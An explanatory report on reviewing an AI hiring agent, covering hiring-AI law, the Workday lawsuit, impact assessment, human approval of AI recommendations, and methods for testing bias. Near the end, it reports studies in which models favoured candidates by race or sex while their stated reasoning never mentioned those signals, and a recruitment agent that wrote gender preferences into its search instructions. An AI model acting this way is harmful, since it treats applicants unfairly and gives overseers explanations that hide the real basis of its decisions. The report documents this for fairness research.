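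The second set comes from the state's privacy agency and applies to businesses above size thresholds. It covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as hiring. A business must carry out a risk assessment before it starts using the technology this way, review the assessment at least every three years, and update it within 45 days of a material change. From January 2027, it must also notify people before using the technology on them, explain on request how it worked, and in many cases let them opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out in hiring if it uses the technology only to assess ability to do the job and can show that the technology works and does not unlawfully discriminate.

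The recruiter's role determines which of these laws apply. Suppose a recruiter reads every application, understands what the agent's score means, treats it as one factor among several and sometimes decides against it. New York's audit law and California's privacy rules would then probably not apply. Colorado's law still could, since a score can materially influence a person's decision. The agent would remain high-risk under the EU Act because it profiles applicants. If the recruiter approves every invitation the agent proposes, the company should expect all four to apply. A company that relies on human involvement to stay outside the rules will need evidence of what its recruiters do, such as how often they decide against the score.

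### Federal agencies

The US rules closest to a full responsible AI review apply to the federal government itself. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Certain uses are presumed to be high-impact, including screening applicants for federal jobs. The memorandum would apply to the hiring agent if a federal agency used it to hire its own staff, but not if a private company did.

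The agency would first have to test the agent in conditions like those it is meant for and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the agent's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. Someone in the agency who did not work on the agent reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After release, the agency must monitor the agent, train its operators, ensure human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices for high-impact systems or stop using those systems.

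An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The second ground is broad, because an agency can describe many delays as obstacles to critical work. Agencies report waivers to the budget office and publish summaries of them, which at least gives outsiders a list of exceptions to question. Outsiders normally have no such list for a private company. Small pilots can also avoid the requirements if the chief AI officer certifies them.

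### When the vendor is liable

In the US, the law mostly affects private companies through lawsuits after something has gone wrong. The case to watch for hiring agents is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's human resources software screened them out because of characteristics such as race, age and disability. Workday argues that it only sells software and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

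The plaintiffs rely largely on disparate impact, meaning that a practice unjustifiably disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing the law on this basis. Fisher Phillips points out that the order does not affect private lawsuits such as this one.

The court had earlier rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because there was no sign that it recruited candidates. It accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that it acted on their behalf. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted this because customers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates.

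In the latest ruling on vendor liability, on 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin went further. She allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed and rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on that of its customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in regulated activities such as screening. The claims can also cover applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a separate ruling that allowed job applicants to bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

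Lin also let a plaintiff pursue the claim that hiring software can screen people out through indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave or gaps in employment history. A vendor that gave its hiring agent access to personnel records could therefore face a claim even if the agent never had a field for disability.

These rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove. The court has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone. Workday calls the claims false. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said it rigorously tests its products under its Responsible AI programme.

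The plaintiffs will not see those test results. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that a magistrate judge ruled on 29 May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated the data. The ruling may encourage companies to test, since bad results are less likely to end up in court, but it also makes the tests less useful as public evidence that a tool is fair. An employer that wanted credit for its testing under California's civil rights rules would probably have to disclose the results and give up the privilege.

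The case may be hard to prove for other reasons too. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, arguing that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This last point is weak evidence of fairness. Most applicants for any job get a rejection or no reply, so similar reports do not show that groups had equal chances. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

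Vendors of hiring agents and their customers may now both have to answer for discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) note that Colorado's new law voids contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts. According to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's IMDA launched a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It applies to organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, whether they build or buy them. Compliance is voluntary, but Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

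The framework has four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to act responsibly. For the hiring agent, a company could start by asking whether the agent needs access to personnel records. It could then require a recruiter to approve each email before the agent sends it, test the complete agent, including its tools, and train recruiters to recognise unreliable scores. After release, the company would monitor the agent's actions and keep a way to stop it.

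This advice addresses tools and permissions much more directly than the EU Act's classification of high-risk uses, and a regulator can revise guidance faster than a parliament can amend a law. But ignoring the advice does not by itself expose a company to a fine or a lawsuit from an applicant. New York's experience suggests that binding rules do not guarantee compliance either, especially when employers decide for themselves whether the rules apply and few people check.

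## What does the ethics review examine?

Most private employers have no legal duty to assess how a hiring agent affects people's rights, so a company that wants an ethics review has to find its questions outside the law. One source is ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary standard from two international standards bodies. The standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines an impact assessment as a "formal, documented process" for considering how a system affects individuals, groups and societies.

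Part of the standard deals with running the process, including when to assess, who is responsible and who approves the result. The rest sets out the written record. ISO/IEC arranges the entries roughly like this:

1. The system's purpose, its intended uses and its unintended uses
2. The data, algorithms and models
3. The places, languages and conditions in which the system will operate
4. The people it affects, directly or otherwise
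5. Its benefits and harms, including harms from failures and foreseeable misuse
6. Measures to address the harms and benefits

Appeals and human oversight have no separate headings, so reviewers also need a fuller list of questions. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, provides one. The researchers collected 382 questions from five existing frameworks, including those of NIST, Microsoft and the Canadian government, and merged similar ones to leave 293, sorted under eight principles. One principle is contestability, meaning that people can challenge a result. Few teams could answer all 293 questions. In trials with eight AI projects, the researchers interviewed each team using 24 to 40 questions, with three to five per principle.

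Most of the questions are yes-or-no, which Lee and colleagues admit can encourage box-ticking. They want teams to support their answers with evidence. For example, if the hiring agent's team says that rejected applicants can appeal, a reviewer should ask who reads the appeals and whether that person can still add someone to the interview list.

### Purpose and alternatives

The review first examines whether the company should build the agent at all. Microsoft's *Responsible AI for agent design* places this question in risk mapping, before teams measure or reduce the risks. Teams find it hard to consider the question seriously once they have a working prototype and a launch date.

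The hiring agent's main purpose is to save recruiters time. If a recruiter takes five minutes to read an application, reading 200 applications a month takes about 17 hours. That is the most reading time the agent can save for this type of job, and reviewers can weigh it against the harms. They can also consider other ways to save that time, such as a shorter application form or an agent that copies qualifications into a table without scoring anyone. Another option is the same agent without the personnel records. Outside applicants have no personnel record, so this data can only help or hurt people who have worked for the company.

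Reviewers should also ask whether the hiring agent's scores predict who would do the job well. If they don't, giving women and men equal scores on average would not make the agent worth using. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* includes a system's scientific validity among the sources of risk.

### People affected

Recruiters use the hiring agent, but most of the people it affects are applicants. The final draft of the ISO/IEC standard defines an interested party to include people who only perceive themselves to be affected. That could cover someone who doesn't apply because they have heard that software rejects people with gaps in their CVs.

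The draft also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer did not intend but that can result from the predictable behaviour of the intended users. Misuse in this sense doesn't require bad intentions. For example, a busy recruiter might read only the ten highest-scoring applications.

The agent also affects workers. The standard's introduction mentions unwanted job losses alongside discriminatory outcomes. Recruiters might keep their jobs but spend more of the day approving the agent's choices. If managers used the agent's log to compare how often each recruiter overrules it, recruiters would have a reason to stop overruling it. The OECD also draws attention to workers outside the employer's organization, such as those who label data or moderate content for AI companies. An employer that buys a model has little influence over their working conditions, but it can ask the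 vendor about them.

### Severity, likelihood and reversibility

The OECD suggests that companies set thresholds in advance for low, medium and high severity and likelihood, so that certain ratings trigger a closer look. Reviewers should examine any severe harm even if it seems unlikely, especially because likelihood is often a guess before release. If they multiplied the two ratings on a scale of one to three, a frequent but trivial harm, such as misspelling applicants' names, would score the same as a rare but grave one, such as rejecting someone because of a disability.

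The review also considers how many people the agent's errors could affect. The hiring agent screens 2,400 applicants a year, so wrongly passing over one in a hundred would affect 24 people a year.

Averages can hide severe harms. A model that seems to rank résumés fairly on average could still treat one group badly for one job, so a company needs to know the result for the job it is filling. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses an experiment by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan in which language models ranked résumés. The original study reported averages for models or occupations. The newer paper argues that risk-analysis concepts, such as the severity of consequences, would make fairness results more useful to people outside research.

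The review should record separately how easily the company can undo each harm. A second email can correct a misspelt name, but the company can't easily make up for a missed interview once someone else has started the job.

### Notice, explanation and appeal

Various laws set minimum requirements for informing applicants. An ethics review can go further and examine whether the information would help them. A notice should reach people before they apply and tell them what the agent does with their application, including which other records it opens.

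Explanations are harder because a language model can produce a plausible reason for a low score that may not be what lowered it. A safer explanation would rely on the log, which shows what data the agent used, and on a recruiter's own reading of the application.

An appeal needs to reach someone with the time and authority to change the outcome before the company fills the job, because afterward the applicant may get little more than an apology.

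### Questions that agents raise

Reviewers need to know whose authority an agent acts under. Microsoft considers it a safeguard that simple agents have only their creator's access, but the people who use an agent may have less access than its creator. If a human resources manager sets up the hiring agent with their own access, recruiters who use it could learn things from its scores and summaries that they aren't allowed to look up themselves. Reviewers should also check whose name the agent sends emails under, since applicants will assume that the person who signed an invitation knows about it.

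The team should list the actions that nobody can undo. A recruiter can delete a draft email but can't take back one that an outsider has read, so it makes sense to require approval before sending. However, the hiring agent's most serious harm comes from leaving someone out, and an approval step won't help there because there is no action to interrupt.

The review examines what the agent remembers, for how long, and whether those memories affect later decisions. If the company rejects someone in March and they apply again in September, a score saved from the first application could put them at a disadvantage they know nothing about. The company could clear all notes on individuals after each hiring round and have a person approve any general preference that the agent keeps.

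Finally, the review examines how agents affect each other and who is responsible for the result. The OECD warns that two AI systems may be harmless separately but cause harm when they interact. Suppose the hiring agent passes its shortlist to a scheduling agent, which drops candidates who don't reply within two days. A candidate on holiday could lose an interview even though both agents worked as their owners intended. The ISO/IEC draft advises organisations to consider whether to carry out a single assessment for interconnected systems. They should do so in this case, because assessing each agent separately would not reveal the problem. The assessment should also name one person responsible for the final outcome, because otherwise the vendor, the recruiters and the IT department could each show that their own part had worked.

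### An extract from the hiring agent's assessment

This extract follows one harm through the record:

| Entry | Hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help recruiters decide whom to interview for one type of job |
| Unintended uses | Decisions on promotion, pay or dismissal |
| People directly affected | About 2,400 applicants a year, some of them current or former employees |
| Harm | The agent finds a former employee's sick leave in the personnel records and lowers their score, so they get no interview |
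| Severity | High: the person loses a chance of a job, possibly because of a disability |
| Likelihood | Unknown before testing; limited to people who have worked for the company |
| Reversibility | Low once the company has filled the job, and the applicant is unlikely to notice |
| Safeguards | Remove access to absence records; test whether signs of sick leave still change the score; have a recruiter read former employees' applications without seeing the score; offer an appeal before the job is filled |
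| Remaining risk | A gap in the CV could have the same effect |
| Responsible person | Head of recruitment |

The first safeguard is the strongest because it removes a cause of the harm and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. It may still be incomplete, because a performance note could mention that the employee had just returned from a long illness, and the agent would then have the information anyway. A reviewer could therefore ask the team to remove the personnel records altogether or explain what the company would lose without them.

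Even then, the agent could lower the score because of a gap in the CV. The team can test how large this effect is and try to reduce it. Someone with enough authority must then accept the remaining effect or refuse to release the agent.

### Does human approval protect applicants?

Teams often list human approval as a safeguard, and it is common in hiring. In a 2024 Resume Builder survey, only 21 per cent of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct a biased AI when they have the final say.

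The researchers recruited people in the United States online and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. For each decision, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. The 16 jobs ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Four candidates were qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included to test whether participants were paying attention. All the candidates were men, and their names and club memberships indicated their race. The researchers had checked that the qualified candidates' work histories were similar in quality.

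Participants made their first decision without AI. They then made three more with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the preferences of three real language models. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

The researchers excluded decisions in which participants chose the unqualified candidate. In all the others, participants had to choose either two White candidates and one from the other group, or the reverse. For high-status jobs, the results were:

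| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people chose a White majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

The figures for people's choices are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. People followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and resisted only a little when the bias was severe. The pattern for low-status jobs was similar, although people followed severe bias slightly less closely.

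Even with the 90 per cent figure, at least one of the three chosen candidates came from the other group, so the figure isn't the share of chosen candidates who were White. The moderate bias towards White candidates works out to interviews for about 88 per cent of White candidates and 63 per cent of the others. The second rate is 0.71 times the first, below the four-fifths warning level. Without AI, the two rates were almost equal.

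People's opinions of the AI were a poor guide to whether they followed it. When it severely favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6 per cent less likely to choose mostly White candidates than without AI. A company therefore can't rely on recruiters' assurances that they discount the agent's scores.

The experiment differs from real hiring. Participants were not professional recruiters, had little time and faced no consequences for a bad choice. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference in an exploratory analysis, but most participants had little of it. The AI in the experiment also gave simple recommendations, whereas the hiring agent gives scores.

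A more important limitation is that the qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, especially as nobody had told the participants that it might be biased. The results don't show that people would accept a clearly weaker candidate on the AI's advice. But when 200 people apply for similar jobs, many will be about equally good, and a biased tie-breaker would repeatedly favour the same group.

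Evidence from a real recruitment platform is more encouraging about human judgment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares recruiters who searched a CV database themselves with AI matching and with a combination of the two. The recruiters' candidate lists were fairer by gender than those of the AI alone, and more deliberation led to fairer results. This fits the experiment, in which people made even choices without AI. Human judgment may protect applicants much more when recruiters form their own view than when they start from the agent's answer.

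A reviewer shouldn't count recruiters' approval as protection against bias without evidence that it works for these recruiters and this agent. Before release, the company could give recruiters applications with deliberately skewed scores and see how many they correct. Recruiters also need to see the applicants the agent left out. If they only approve or reject its proposed invitations, they can't invite an applicant whose score was unfairly low.

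Reading every application before seeing the scores would take recruiters the 17 hours a month that the agent was meant to save. They could instead read a random sample of the low-scoring applications without the scores, along with any group of applications that the assessment singles out. This would miss some individual mistakes but could reveal a pattern. Approval is still worthwhile for other harms, such as an email to the wrong person, which a recruiter can spot quickly.

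Wilson and colleagues also tested a form of bias training in which some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures unconscious associations, before choosing candidates. This raised the selection of candidates who did not fit common stereotypes by up to 13 per cent. However, the overall effect of task order depended on the status of the job, and none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test might be a useful addition, but its effect is too uncertain for it to be the main safeguard.

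### Giving affected people a say

Reviewers can ask applicants and employees what they would object to, rather than guessing. The OECD recommends that companies involve workers, their representatives and trade unions when developing policies on AI risk, and listen to affected communities when looking for risks. The ISO/IEC draft mentions labour representatives among the people who can contribute to an assessment.

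In parts of Europe, companies may have to consult a works council before they introduce certain software. Microsoft says that the councils' powers depend on local laws and agreements, and that they are often interested in tools that could monitor employees or influence their behaviour. For example, they conducted an additional review of Microsoft's Employee Self-Service Agent.

An agent may go through the review more than once. According to Microsoft's *How to deploy transformational enterprise-wide agents*, the company repeats its assessments, including works council evaluations for sensitive cases, when a team gives an agent new sources of knowledge or connects it to other systems. It gives the example of merging a human resources agent with an IT helpdesk agent to create the Employee Self-Service Agent. Repeating the review at that point is sensible because employees may not mind telling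 an IT agent about a broken laptop but may object if the same agent also handles questions about their sick leave.

Microsoft's *The case for AI in employee assistance* advises other companies to seek the councils' feedback early. It says that once councils learn how the company protects privacy and applies its responsible AI rules, they become "enthusiastic supporters" and can help promote the agent. Microsoft sells this agent and describes the benefit mainly as faster approval and adoption. A list of what the councils asked for and what the company changed would be better evidence that employees had influence.

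They had plenty to discuss, because Microsoft planned to stop employees from emailing a central human resources address for help and have them go to the agent first. It also aimed for employees to resolve 40 per cent of their problems without opening a support ticket. The agent can pass people on to a human, but the plan still changes how an employee with a delicate problem gets help and the work of the staff who used to answer the emails.

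A works council could raise similar points about the hiring agent on behalf of recruiters and of employees who apply for other jobs in the company. But it doesn't represent outside applicants, who make up most of the people affected and have no organisation of their own. The company could interview recent applicants, including some it rejected, and consult disability groups or a local job centre. Rejected applicants might worry about things the product team overlooked, such as never hearing back or not knowing whether a person had read their application.

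### Who decides which harms count?

The result of an impact assessment depends on which harms the assessors list and how serious they consider them. The assessors usually work for the company that wants to use the agent. Lee and colleagues reviewed 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk and found that they relied mainly on assessors' subjective judgments, which can bias the results. Many also covered too narrow a range of affected people. Critics can therefore argue that an assessment may make a company's own priorities look like an objective finding.

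This can happen even with a detailed form. In the Canadian hiring pilot, for example, the team saw little to no impact on candidates' economic interests.

Standard lists can make it harder to leave a harm out. According to BSI, which publishes the British edition of ISO/IEC 42005, the standard's list of harms and benefits covers factors including fairness, safety, privacy and transparency. Combining questions from several countries, as Lee and colleagues did, also reduces dependence on one organisation's view. But a team using a list can still rate a harm dishonestly. Honest ratings are more likely if someone outside the product team sets them, preferably before anyone has worked out what the safeguards would cost.

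Companies can also bring in outsiders. The OECD suggests they consider appointing independent experts to the committee that oversees their work on AI risk. This is useful, although a company that chooses its own experts can choose ones who are likely to agree with it. Works councils are more independent because employees elect them, but they don't represent everyone an agent affects.

Defenders of impact assessments can also argue that somebody has to decide which harms matter anyway, and that a written record at least lets others challenge the decision. This argument works well for Canada's published forms, but it is weaker for a private company that doesn't publish its assessments. The company could publish the harms it considered and how it rated them without revealing much about how the agent works. Applicants and their advocates could then point out what was missing.

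## How is an agent tested for bias before release?

Before testing, the hiring agent's impact assessment listed the likelihood of an unfair rejection as unknown. Testers have two main ways to find out. They can run the agent on past applications and compare how often it invites people from different groups. They can also give it copies of one application that differ only in a detail that suggests the applicant's group, such as the name. An agent can pass one test and fail the other, so the company should do both.

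### Comparing outcomes on past applications

Suppose testers disconnect the hiring agent's email tool and run it on 2,000 past applications. They know which of two groups each applicant belongs to, and recruiters have judged who was qualified:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,200 | 800 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified applicants the agent invites | 240 | 120 |
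| Other applicants the agent invites | 60 | 24 |

Testers can calculate several measures from these numbers:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Invited ÷ applicants | 300 ÷ 1,200 = 25% | 144 ÷ 800 = 18% |
| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 1 | 18% ÷ 25% = 0.72 |
| Equal opportunity | Qualified and invited ÷ qualified | 240 ÷ 400 = 60% | 120 ÷ 240 = 50% |
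| Precision | Qualified and invited ÷ invited | 240 ÷ 300 = 80% | 120 ÷ 144 = 83% |

The hiring agent's impact ratio is 0.72, so it fails the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. To pass, it would have needed to invite 160 people from Group B, 16 more than it did.

The rule comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, and its official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment discrimination law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rescission rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. Companies still have reason to calculate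 the ratio, because applicants can sue under state laws and New York's bias audits include it.

An impact ratio does not show whether a gap could be due to chance. For that, testers can divide the difference between the selection rates by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by luck:

z = (0.25 − 0.18) ÷ √(0.222 × 0.778 × (1/1,200 + 1/800)) ≈ 3.7

Here 0.222 is the share of all 2,000 applicants whom the agent invites, and 0.778 is the share it does not invite. If the agent invited both groups at the same rate, a gap this large would appear in only about 2 of every 10,000 tests. With only a few dozen applications, the same ratio could easily be due to chance.

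Equal opportunity requires the agent to invite qualified people from every group to interview at the same rate. The hiring agent invites 60 per cent of qualified people in Group A and 50 per cent in Group B. At Group A's rate, another 24 qualified people in Group B would have got an interview. This gap is also unlikely to be due to chance, with a z of about 2.5.

Precision is the share of invited people who are qualified. Recruiters would notice it because they meet only the people the agent invites. Precision is three points higher for Group B, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance here. Even a real difference would not necessarily be good for Group B's members, because it can mean that the agent invites them only when they are especially strong.

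### Why the measures disagree

Testers can count the qualified people whom the agent invites in two ways. They can start from everyone who is qualified and take the share the agent invites, or start from everyone the agent invites and take the share who are qualified. Both give the same number, so for any group:

selection rate = share of applicants who are qualified × share of the qualified who are invited ÷ precision

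For Group A this is 33.3% × 60% ÷ 80% = 25%. For Group B it is 30% × 50% ÷ 83.3% = 18%. Dividing the second line by the first splits the impact ratio into its causes:

0.72 = 0.90 × 0.83 × 0.96

The 0.90 reflects Group B's slightly smaller share of qualified applicants, the 0.83 reflects the lower rate at which the agent invites those qualified applicants, and the 0.96 reflects the difference in precision. If only the share of qualified applicants had differed, the ratio would have been 0.90 and the agent would have passed the four-fifths rule. The company therefore can't attribute the result to weaker applications from Group B.

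Suppose the developer improves the agent so that, in both groups, it invites 60 per cent of qualified people and has a precision of 80 per cent. It then invites 180 people from Group B, of whom 144 are qualified. The selection rates are still unequal, at 25 per cent for Group A and 22.5 per cent for Group B. The agent also invites unqualified people at different rates, 7.5 per cent in Group A (60 of 800) and 6.4 per cent in Group B (36 of 560).

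The developer could raise Group B's selection rate to 25 per cent by having the agent invite 20 more people from that group. If they were all unqualified, precision for Group B would fall to 72 per cent. If they were all qualified, the agent would invite 68 per cent of the qualified people in Group B, compared with 60 per cent in Group A. In both cases, correcting the selection rate would create a gap between the groups on another measure.

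Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that this conflict is unavoidable. The rate at which an agent invites unqualified people depends on the other quantities:

rate for the unqualified = (share qualified ÷ share unqualified) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × rate for the qualified

If an agent has the same precision for two groups and invites qualified people from each at the same rate, the last two factors are equal. The first factor differs unless the groups have the same share of qualified people. When it differs, the agent must invite unqualified people from the two groups at different rates, except in special cases such as an agent that never invites anyone unqualified.

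In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores. They considered three fairness conditions. A score of 70 per cent, for example, should mean a 70 per cent chance of being qualified in every group. Qualified people should get the same average score in every group, and so should unqualified people. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal shares of qualified people.

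Companies can misuse these results to excuse any gap. The theorems prove that some differences must remain when groups differ, but the unavoidable ones are small in this example. The agent does not have to invite 60 per cent of the qualified people in one group and 50 per cent in the other.

A company still has to decide which measure matters most, preferably before seeing the results. For a hiring agent, equal opportunity is a sensible first choice because the main harm is that a qualified person misses an interview. The company should report the impact ratio alongside equal opportunity, partly because a court may look at the ratio and partly because equal opportunity depends on a judgment about who is qualified, which could itself be biased.

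### Who counts as qualified?

The selection rate needs only a count of applicants and invitations, but the other measures need someone to decide who was qualified. If past recruiters underrated Group B, using their judgments will make the agent look fairer than it is. Suppose they marked 40 qualified people in Group B as unqualified, and the agent rejected all of them. The agent would then have invited 120 of the 280 qualified people in Group B, which is 43 per cent rather than the measured 50 per cent.

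Job performance is a more direct measure of who was qualified, but the company has it only for people it hired. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for companies applying the EU AI Act, including whether measures such as job success suit the particular use and whether the tests can detect bias inherited from earlier data. For the hiring agent, two recruiters could independently reassess a sample of old applications without seeing names or the original decisions. If they disagree with the old judgments more often for Group B, the testers should correct the data before relying on the results.

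### Testing with pairs of applications

In a paired test, testers copy an application and change only a sign of group membership. Economists have long studied employers this way, answering job advertisements with matching CVs under different names. To test the hiring agent, testers could run 100 past applications through it twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. They would compare the two average scores and count the flips, meaning pairs in which the agent invites only one version.

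A flip can come from noise rather than bias, because a language model can score the same application differently on different runs. Testers therefore need to measure this noise by running the same application several times.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgentFairBench* how they got this comparison wrong in an early draft. They gave each fictional applicant six names, covering three ethnic groups and both sexes, and measured the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores. They then compared this spread with the difference between two runs under one name. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers normally lie further apart than two random numbers. With bell-shaped noise, the factor is 2.25 even without bias, so nearly all of their finding was an artefact. The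 right comparison is with the spread among six runs under the same name.

The corrected analysis covered 7,909 decisions by four models in hiring, lending and medical triage. Of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt, four showed a consistent difference between the name groups. All four were in hiring, and in each, white men's names had the lowest average score, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. The test used only 24 applicant profiles and five names per group, so it can't fully separate the effect of a group from the effect of particular names.

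Names are also an imprecise signal because they can suggest social class as well as ethnicity. Morla and colleagues confirmed that the two were correlated in the names they used. They did not test age, which would have to appear in the profile. For its recruitment test, *HALF* (2025) put a phrase such as "Arab female software engineer" at the start of otherwise neutral résumés. This makes the group clear but the résumé less like a real application.

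Models can still be biased when names are removed from résumés. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés written for Singapore. Languages helped the models infer ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. Résumés that suggested a Chinese or Caucasian man did systematically better than those that suggested a Malay or Indian woman. An agent could therefore pass a test that changes only names and still treat candidates differently because of a language or sports club on their résumé.

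A language model can generate the copies, so large tests take little manual work. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) does this in two steps, first writing a neutral application and then adding signs that the applicant belongs to a particular group. It acknowledges that the model may add stereotypes in the second step. If the woman's version also sounds less ambitious, a lower score could reflect the wording rather than her sex. Someone should therefore read a sample of the pairs before the test starts.

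Even perfect pairs miss some forms of bias. Suppose the hiring agent marks down every applicant with a two-year career break. The man's and woman's copies of an application contain the same break, so they get the same score and the agent passes. But if more women than men in the real applicant pool have taken such breaks, the agent will invite fewer women. Only the comparison on past applications would reveal this. The company would then have to ask whether a career break helps predict how well someone would do the job.

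### Bias that appears in realistic prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether models that pass a simple paired test also pass a more realistic one. The researchers took 111 real IT résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, and the researchers averaged the results across the four.

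In the simple version, these warnings worked. Interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by about two percentage points or less in the four open models. The researchers then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points.

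GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models of the time, also showed gaps of 6 to 9 points with Meta's details when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this last test because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. Across all the tests, gaps reached about 12 points after averaging and 15 points with particular warnings.

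Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The gaps were smaller for sex than for race, and they stayed about the same when the researchers removed the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page. Morla and colleagues also found lower scores for White men's names. Other experiments have found models favouring White candidates, so testers should look for gaps in either direction.

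The models' explanations did not help to detect the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or sex. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and found no acknowledgment of the signal in its reasoning. A reviewer can therefore learn little about whether the hiring agent is biased from explanations that mention only experience and skills.

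College affiliations had a similar effect to names. The researchers anonymised résumés and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Colleges can also signal prestige or region, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

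Changing the model's internal activity worked better than the written warnings. The researchers identified patterns in that activity that correspond to race and sex, then set them to a neutral midpoint for every applicant. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in all their tests. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. A company that buys its hiring agent usually can't do this itself because it has no access to the model's internals, but it could ask whether the vendor has tried it.

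The experiment still left out much of real hiring, including detailed job descriptions. It covered only two racial groups and used models that are no longer current. The smaller gaps that Morla and colleagues found in 2026 don't prove that the problem is solved in newer models, because those tests used invented profiles and didn't include an employer's full instructions. Testers should give the hiring agent the exact instructions, company description and selection limits it will have after release.

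### Where bias can enter a run

In each of these tests, a model made a single decision, but the hiring agent takes several steps before it gives a score. Suppose it processes an application from a woman who used to work for the company.

The agent first searches for information. Its search terms may already favour one group, or it may look for records on some applicants but not others. In *From Personalization to Prejudice*, Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models to build a recruitment agent that remembers recruiters' earlier choices. They found that 60.5 per cent of the instructions it wrote before searching for candidates mentioned a gender preference. A test of the final scores alone would miss people who never reached the scoring stage.

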